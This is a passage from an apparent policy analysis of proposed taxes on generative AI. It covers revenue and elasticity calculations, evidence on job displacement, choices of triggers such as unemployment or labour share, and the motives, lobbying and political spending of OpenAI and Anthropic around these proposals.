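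| Growth each year from $131 billion | Revenue in late 2028 | Yield at 3% | Revenue reaches $600 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $131 billion | $3.9 billion | never |
| 25% | $205 billion | $6.1 billion | 2033 |
| 50% | $295 billion | $8.8 billion | 2030 |
| Doubling | $524 billion | $15.7 billion | early 2029 |
| Tripling | $1.2 trillion | $35 billion | spring 2028 |

If revenue doubled in the first year, grew by 50% in the second and then by 25% a year, it would pass $600 billion in late 2030.

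By then the payroll loss might be much more than 1%. On the $20,000 service in the running example, the tax collects $600 while the government loses $9,180 in payroll tax. If all $600 billion were spent on services like that one, they would replace 30 million workers and remove $275 billion in payroll tax, while the 3% tax would raise $18 billion. The tax would cover the lost payroll tax only if no more than about one in 15 of the services replaced a worker. Corporate tax on the employers' savings and new jobs for the displaced workers would offset some of the loss, but neither depends on a token tax.

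The ordinary tax system could gain far more from a boom than a tax on generative AI would raise. In a study excerpted by TaxProf Blog, the Budget Lab at Yale projects an extra $216 billion in revenue for 2030, which is 36 times what a 3% tax on the whole generative AI market would raise today.

### Raising money or slowing AI

Gordon and Patel argue that a tax can't do much of both. According to *The State of the AI Economy*, a summary of Exponential View's research, each 10% fall in the price of tokens raises their use by 12% to 18%. Near the upper end of that range, a 1% rise in price cuts use by about 1.5%. The table illustrates the conflict with a rough calculation, which applies that figure to the two developers' $131 billion and assumes that they pass the whole tax on to customers.

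| Tax rate | Price of the $20,000 service | Fall in AI use | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $20,600 | 4% | $3.8 billion |
| 10% | $22,000 | 13% | $11 billion |
| 50% | $30,000 | 46% | $36 billion |
| 100% | $40,000 | 65% | $46 billion |
| 200% | $60,000 | 81% | $50 billion |
| 300% | $80,000 | 88% | $49 billion |

Revenue peaks at a rate of 200%. Raising the rate from 100% to 200% removes almost half of the remaining AI use and brings in only $4 billion more. Even at 200%, the employer in the example replaces the worker, who costs $64,590. The tax saves that job only at a rate above 223%, where further increases reduce revenue.

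A general tax on AI use would first end the uses that are barely worth their price. For example, a hospital might value an AI service that drafts nurses' notes at $25,000 a year and cancel it at a 50% tax, with no effect on nurses' jobs. The employer who saves $44,590 by replacing someone would be among the last to cancel. The tax is therefore a poor way to protect jobs, even at rates that badly damage the industry.

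It is uncertain how customers would respond to higher prices. Tokens became cheaper while models improved, so part of the extra use must have come from better models. Customers might therefore react less to a tax than the table suggests, in which case the tax would raise more and slow AI less. But customers who switched to an untaxed open-weight model would reduce the revenue without reducing the displacement.

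Gordon and Patel's larger worry is that a tax on AI would create a "fiscal illusion", in which Congress believes it has dealt with the debt. CBO expects federal debt to rise from 101% of GDP now to 175% by 2056. Gordon and Patel calculate that it would still reach about 126% in the most favourable of the AI scenarios that Dynan and colleagues modelled. Taxing capital owners' gains at ordinary income rates would bring debt below today's share of GDP, which no plausible tax on tokens would come close to doing.

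### Has displacement started?

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) is the most cited evidence that AI has begun to displace workers. It uses monthly records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare age groups in occupations more and less exposed to AI. From late 2022 to mid-2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to the least exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Pay barely changed, so employers seem to have adjusted by employing fewer young people, mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks rather than to help with them.

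The 13% figure compares workers at the same firm, so it allows for anything that affected a whole company. But the decline may have had other causes. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and a change in tax rules made software research more expensive. The decline remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology companies. The Tax Foundation still says there is only a weak case that AI is the main cause of slow entry-level hiring. It cites work by the Budget Lab at Yale that found changes in the labour force similar to those from earlier technologies.

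In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), two economists at Anthropic, measured exposure differently, by combining what language models could do in each occupation with what people use Claude for at work. In US household survey data, unemployment had not risen systematically among the most exposed workers since late 2022. They estimated that a doubling of that group's unemployment rate, from 3% to 6%, would have been easy to see. But among people aged 22 to 25, the rate of starting a job in an exposed occupation was about 14% lower than in 2022, a result that was only just statistically significant. Anthropic has an interest in the answer, though a finding that AI was hurting graduates would not reflect well on the company.

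Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found even less in Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, they surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, at 7,000 workplaces, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time on average. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, the average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the data ruled out one larger than 1%.

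These results are more consistent than they first appear. If three million young Americans worked in exposed occupations, a 13% fall would be 390,000 jobs, or about 0.2% of the labour force. That is serious for the graduates concerned but would barely show in national unemployment. The more important limitation is that the Danish data end in 2024 and the ADP data in mid-2025, before the surge in paid use of AI agents that rapidly raised the developers' revenue in 2026. The studies are good evidence that chatbots did not cause mass displacement, but much weaker evidence about the current effects of agents.

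The labour share has changed more noticeably. According to the International Business Times (December 2026), employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This figure is lower than the 57% to 60% in other estimates because it leaves out the self-employed.

A falling labour share doesn't prove displacement either. The share fell from about 58% in 1970 to near 53% in the early 2010s, long before modern AI. It can also fall when nobody loses pay. If workers earn $50 of every $100 of income and profits then rise by $2, workers still earn $50, but their share drops to 49%. Record profits at chipmakers could lower the share this way even while AI created jobs.

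### Start now or wait?

Weinberg wants to collect the money now so that it is available when displacement peaks. If the two developers' revenue doubled each year, a 3% tax would raise about $17 billion over its first two years. That would pay for 26 extra weeks of benefits for 1.5 million people, equivalent to less than one percentage point of unemployment. His 10% surcharge would raise about $57 billion if customers didn't cut back, enough for nearly five million people.

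Saving in advance helps a government less than a household, because a government can borrow in a slump. A federal trust fund also holds Treasury bonds, so the government would spend the cash straight away and owe it to the fund. The fund would still help politically, since a later Congress would find it harder to refuse money set aside for displaced workers. Borrowing may also become harder. Gordon and Patel warn that rising interest costs leave less room to respond to a wave of displacement, and Anthropic notes that if displacement came with inflation or a fiscal crisis, governments might have to rely on reforms that need no new spending.

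The better argument for an early start is that building a tax and a benefit system takes time. Anthropic points out that many states run unemployment insurance on old computer systems, which took months to deliver emergency extensions during the pandemic and made billions of dollars in improper payments. More money in a trust fund would not have solved that. Starting with a low tax would also show officials which sales companies report, how they bundle products and how many customers switch to untaxed models, before the rate is high enough to matter much.

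But the tax would reduce AI use immediately, while displacement may never reach the scale the tax's supporters expect. The Tax Foundation says it would be a mistake to design tax policy around the extreme end of the range. In the calculation above, a 3% tax reduces AI use by about 4%, which is a small loss. A 10% tax reduces it by about 13%, which is a lot to give up as insurance while the clearest evidence of harm concerns young workers in a few occupations.

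Rep. Greg Casar's bill is a compromise, since the tax rate starts low and rises with unemployment, "so the program can grow if the need for jobs grows", as his office put it. The bill's success depends on whether unemployment is the right measure for setting the rate.

### Is unemployment the right trigger?

Anthropic's tiers, Casar's tax and Senator Schatz's planned jobs response all depend on some version of the unemployment rate. Companies can't change that rate by relabelling a product, but it counts only people who have no job and are looking for one.

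Suppose two million Americans lose their jobs to AI. Unemployment was 4.1% in September, or about seven million people. If all two million look for work, the rate rises to 5.3%. If they all stop looking, it stays at 4.1%. Casar's U-4 measure would include the discouraged workers among them, but not those who retired early or went back to college. Young people who are never hired may also go back to college, which could be one reason Massenkoff and McCrory found slower hiring but no rise in unemployment.

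Falling pay doesn't affect the unemployment rate. If a displaced bookkeeper moves from a $60,000 job to a $40,000 one, the government loses $3,060 a year in payroll tax.

| What happens to the worker | Unemployment rate | Employment rate, ages 25 to 54 | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for another job | rises | falls | usually falls |
| Stops looking | hardly changes | falls | usually falls |
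| Takes a lower-paid job | no change | no change | usually falls |
| Graduate who stays in college | no change | no change | usually falls |

The employment rate of people aged 25 to 54 would be a better trigger for benefits than the unemployment rate alone. It also reflects people who have stopped looking for work, and an ageing population or longer education doesn't distort it much. It still misses graduates under 25 and pay cuts.

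The labour share is the most sensitive of the three and the closest to the problem of a shrinking tax base, but it would be a bad trigger for benefits. In a recession, profits usually fall before wages, so the share tends to rise just as people lose their jobs. Benefits tied to it could therefore shrink when people most needed them.

That drawback is an advantage for a tax, because a rate that rose as the labour share fell would charge companies more when profits were high and less in a banking crisis. Casar's schedule would do the reverse. Congress could therefore tie benefits to employment and taxes to the labour share. It would need to average the share over a year or more, because the figures come out quarterly and statisticians revise them.

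The threshold would be the hardest part to agree on. If the tax were set to start when workers' share of income fell to 50%, it would already have started, with unemployment at 4.1%. If the threshold were 48%, about another $500 billion of yearly income would have to shift from workers to owners first.

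## Why would AI companies ask to be taxed?

Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have raised the idea of taxing AI, even though the 3% tax that Dario Amodei suggested would cost the two companies about $3.9 billion a year combined. Neither company has asked Congress to pass a particular tax. For an article published on September 1, 2026, Osmonbekov asked both whether they supported the proposed AI taxes or public ownership, and neither responded. Neither appears to have taken a public position on those bills since. The closest either has come is a remark by Anthropic's Peter McCrory, who said at Harvard later that month that token taxes needed more research.

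What needs explaining, then, is why the companies talk about taxes but stop short of backing one. They may have several motives at once.

### Concern about jobs

The companies say they expect disruption and want governments to prepare for it. According to Fortune, Amodei wrote in June that he warns of job losses to give policymakers and businesses the best chance to adapt, not because he wants to be a "prophet of doom".

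The dates partly support him. Sam Altman proposed a tax on companies, payable in shares, in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Amodei named his 3% rate more than a year before Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill with a similar rate. Neither man was responding to a tax that Congress was about to pass.

But a chief executive loses nothing by suggesting a tax that is nowhere near becoming law. Keeping to that position as a tax becomes more likely is a better test, and on the whole the companies didn't do so. By June 2026, when Democrats were already calling for token taxes, Anthropic had moved them from its moderate scenario to its most extreme one. In late May, seven weeks after OpenAI published its paper, Altman said that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). He may have been following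 the evidence, which showed little displacement at that point.

### A milder law than the alternative

Amodei has been open about a second motive. He told billionaires that if they didn't support a good tax, they would get a bad one. A 3% tax would cost Anthropic about $2.4 billion a year at current revenue, while Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would take half the company, worth more than $480 billion at its June valuation. That is equal to about 200 years of the 3% tax.

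How real the threat is depends partly on Republicans, who are divided. Senator Josh Hawley told Roll Call that the push to tax AI companies was "not bad". Senator Mike Rounds, who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, said a tax would slow American developers and move the work elsewhere.

A company trying to shape a tax law would probably suggest a rate or comment on Casar's formula. OpenAI and Anthropic have done neither, which fits this motive only if they think the current bills will fail. That is a reasonable guess, since all the bills lapse in January 2027.

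### Reputation before a share sale

Both companies are preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had sent the US securities regulator draft documents for a share sale. It published its economic framework nine days later. A company seeking investors gains from looking responsible, especially when its industry is unpopular. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

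Amodei suggested the tax a year before the share sale, so the sale can't explain where the idea came from, though it may explain why Anthropic released a full policy package when it did. Even so, proposing a tax is a strange way to appeal to investors. If Anthropic eventually had a 30% profit margin and couldn't pass the tax on to customers, a 3% tax on revenue would take a tenth of its profit.

Anthropic also told investors that its views on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. This suggests that speaking out could hurt the company, but the warning is weak evidence of candour because companies selling shares have to disclose their main risks. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains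 that the filing has little about the risks to people other than investors and calls for a second prospectus to cover them.

### Advertising, or a "policymercial"

A warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs also implies that AI can do those jobs. An employer who could save $44,590 by replacing a $60,000 worker may therefore see the warning as a sales pitch.

Selling AI can't be the only reason companies warn about job losses, because they have also played the danger down. Anthropic's economists have reported little sign of AI affecting the unemployment figures. Nvidia's Jensen Huang promotes AI by promising more jobs, so frightening people isn't the obvious way to sell it.

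The fullest version of the advertising charge concerns OpenAI's April paper. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, calls the paper "marketing copy dressed as policy proposals". He gives several reasons:

- One proposal would help workers start companies by using AI for the overheads, with no stated role for government. Salvaggio calls that a product pitch.
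- A section on the "right to AI" moves from schools and libraries that lack access to a request for faster building of the energy supply that AI needs.
- The public wealth fund would tie social programmes to the AI industry's success.
- OpenAI asks governments to create ways for the public to influence how AI models behave, which it could do itself tomorrow.

These criticisms are fair to the parts of the paper they address, but they apply much less well to its tax ideas. Higher capital gains taxes would not help OpenAI sell ChatGPT subscriptions, and its executives and investors would have to pay those taxes.

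Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism", according to Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*. He argued that changes this large need heavy political work, so a company that publishes the ideas without doing that work can appear constructive while nothing happens. He would rather the industry put its political money and lobbying skill behind the agenda. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser on AI, told Goldman that she had heard most of the ideas at Senate forums in 2023 and 2024, but that a way to carry them out was missing.

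### The case for taking the paper seriously

OpenAI presented the paper as a starting point, and policy debates often begin with loose ideas that other people turn into laws. Lucia Velasco of the Inter-American Development Bank told Goldman that OpenAI is "the most interested party" in the outcome, but that this was no reason to dismiss the paper. She thinks the company is right that governments still treat AI as a technology problem rather than a structural change in the economy, but she doesn't want the conversation OpenAI started to end with OpenAI. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that has clashed with OpenAI, called the paper a real improvement on the company's earlier ones.

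In the magazine Noema, Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* accepts that readers should suspect self-interest in any big technology company's proposals. He still finds OpenAI's paper "more visionary and comprehensive" than anything policymakers had produced, and blames Congress and the Democratic Party for leaving a vacuum. The wealth fund interests him most. If productivity no longer depends on jobs, he argues, people need to own part of what produces the wealth, and the richest 10% of Americans now hold 93% of shares.

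Gardels's case was stronger in April than it is now. Since then, members of Congress have published bills with rates, formulas and agencies to run them, while OpenAI still hasn't given a figure for any of the taxes it proposes. The tax research it is paying for won't appear until 2027.

### One rule for every firm

Anthropic argues that no firm can realistically slow down alone. That is also a reason to want a compulsory tax, which its rivals would have to pay too. If this were its main motive, the company would probably also support binding rules in other areas.

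Anthropic's record mostly fits. It disagreed with OpenAI and Google over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

OpenAI's record fits less well. It lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto SB 1047, a California bill that would have required outside audits and incident reports, and he did. Salvaggio points out that the April paper proposes similar measures, though he says OpenAI may have objected to a state making the rules or to the details of the bill. He also says the company pushed to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act.

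A rule that applies to every AI company can still favour large ones. If a token tax required audited records, a start-up might pay almost as much for the audit as Anthropic would, out of far less revenue.

### Money in politics

The companies and their leaders have put money behind some of their views, so their payments are a useful check on what they publish.

| Who paid | What for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
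| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Dario Amodei | Public First | $1 million |
| Anthropic | Public First Action, not to be spent on elections | $40 million |
| Anthropic | research on policies for workers | $200 million |
| Anthropic | fellowships for people early in their careers | $150 million |
| OpenAI | policy research grants | $1 million, plus credits for its models |

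Leading the Future and Public First are networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national set of AI rules that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Leading the Future's other big donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections.

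The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost the Democratic primary in June. Calvin told Goldman that he hoped OpenAI would stop "attacking politicians pushing the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing".

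OpenAI denies the connection. It wrote in June that no outside political group speaks for it, and Brockman said he gave the money in a personal capacity, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). That month he told staff he had no plans to give more because the super PAC had become a distraction. OpenAI employees had criticised the gift as an attempt by company leaders to block regulation, and a group of them pledged over $200,000 to a rival super PAC.

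The separation is not complete. Goldman describes Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, as a force behind Leading the Future, and Lehane's team wrote the April paper. This overlap is the best evidence for Leicht's accusation, since the industry's political effort went into limiting regulation while no campaign supported the tax ideas.

Neither network appears to have campaigned for or against a tax on AI, so their spending is better evidence of views on regulation than on tax. It could still affect tax, because the national rules Leading the Future wants might also block state token taxes. In the week he introduced his bill, Casar urged fellow Democrats to refuse Leading the Future's money, Common Dreams reported.

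The money may not have bought much influence. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the networks mostly avoided close races after the fight over Bores, and that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections. Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

### Asking for tax relief

Five months before OpenAI suggested higher taxes on capital, it asked for a tax break on its largest investments. In an October 27 letter to the White House science office, Lehane (2025) proposed extending the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, which Congress created for chip factories, to AI data centres, AI servers and parts for the power grid. The credit is worth 35% of the cost, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025).

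The credit would be worth far more than any token tax under discussion would collect. Lehane expected more than $400 billion of investment at OpenAI's "Stargate" data-centre sites within three years. If all of it qualified, the credit would be worth $140 billion, about as much as a 3% tax on OpenAI's current revenue would raise in 93 years. The real figure would be lower, because some spending wouldn't qualify and OpenAI's partners would claim part of the credit. But even a tenth of $140 billion would equal about nine years of the tax.

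Senator Elizabeth Warren objected in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). She argued that taxpayers would carry the risk while executives and investors took the gains, and noted that OpenAI had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025. She also accused the company of seeking loan guarantees for its data centres. This overstated the case, since Lehane's letter asks for loans and guarantees for manufacturers of things like transformers and copper, and a tax credit for data centres. Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't want a bailout.

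An investment credit and a higher tax on profits are compatible. Many economists would tax what an investment earns but not the equipment itself. A 35% credit goes much further than leaving equipment untaxed, because the government would pay over a third of the cost of the machines. That would widen the gap between the taxes on workers and on equipment, and this gap is part of the reason for taxing automated labour.

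The request also makes it harder to see OpenAI as volunteering to pay more. In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper, Ramzanali (2026) argues that tax preferences already help fund the AI boom, which contributes little to public revenue. One of his 34 options is to make data centres ineligible for federal tax breaks, the opposite of what Lehane asked for.

### What Anthropic's $200 million pays for

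Anthropic's research fund is the largest sum either company has committed to the problem of displaced workers. In Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), published in July, the company says it will mostly make grants of $5 million to $30 million, enough for between about seven and 40 projects. It wants large trials and pilots, and lists these among the things it might fund:

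- tests of tax credits for companies that retain workers
- long-running cash payments, large enough to live on, to see how people use their time
- guaranteed public jobs for displaced or long-term unemployed people
- a "fire drill" in which a state rapidly expands a training programme, to see whether it would cope in a crisis

Some of the money could go to tax research. Anthropic wants to know who would bear a tax on tokens, profits or capital gains, how each would affect the use of AI, and which combination of tax and payment would leave households best off.

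The commitment costs Anthropic money, so it is better evidence of concern than an essay. But it is small compared with the tax Amodei suggested, which would collect $200 million from Anthropic every month. If the whole fund went directly to displaced workers, it would give about 16,700 people $1,000 a month for one year. Research doesn't replace anyone's pay, but it could be worth more than that if it stops governments from spending billions on programmes that don't work.

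### Company money and research

Several economists who study these taxes have ties to the companies that would pay them. The best known is Anton Korinek, whose paper with Lee Lockwood is among the most detailed on taxing AI. According to the Brookings page for the paper, he holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, and the company had no input into the analysis and no right to review it. UVA Darden (2025), the business school where Korinek teaches, reported that he saw the role as a way to tell decision-makers about the "economic implications of what they are creating".

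The tie became closer in March 2026, when Anthropic announced that Korinek was joining its economic research team, on leave from his university. At the same time, it hired Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI. It makes sense to read Korinek's later work as that of an Anthropic researcher, whatever the disclosure on the earlier paper says.

Korinek and Lockwood would not apply a token tax to AI that businesses buy, which would suit Anthropic because it would spare a large share of the company's sales. But they base this exemption on Diamond and Mirrlees's theorem, and anyone can check whether it applies. They also recommend heavy taxes on unusually high returns, including those from a monopoly in AI, which Anthropic would have little reason to welcome. Nothing in the paper suggests that the company influenced the result.

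OpenAI's grant to the Tax Foundation doesn't prove influence. The foundation's analyst criticised token taxes before the grant, so the money can't have produced that opinion. OpenAI could still choose whom to fund, and it chose a group already sceptical of a tax that OpenAI would owe. But the other recipients cover a wide range of political views, which makes a deliberate slant less likely.

More seriously, Anthropic's funding may influence which questions researchers ask. Few funders offer $30 million for a single trial of a labour policy, so questions Anthropic leaves off its list may go unstudied. In its framework, Anthropic is open to rules on the pace of displacement, but none of the projects it lists would test a limit on layoffs or a slower release of AI tools. Anthropic says it welcomes ambitious proposals outside its priorities, so a researcher could still ask it to fund such a test.
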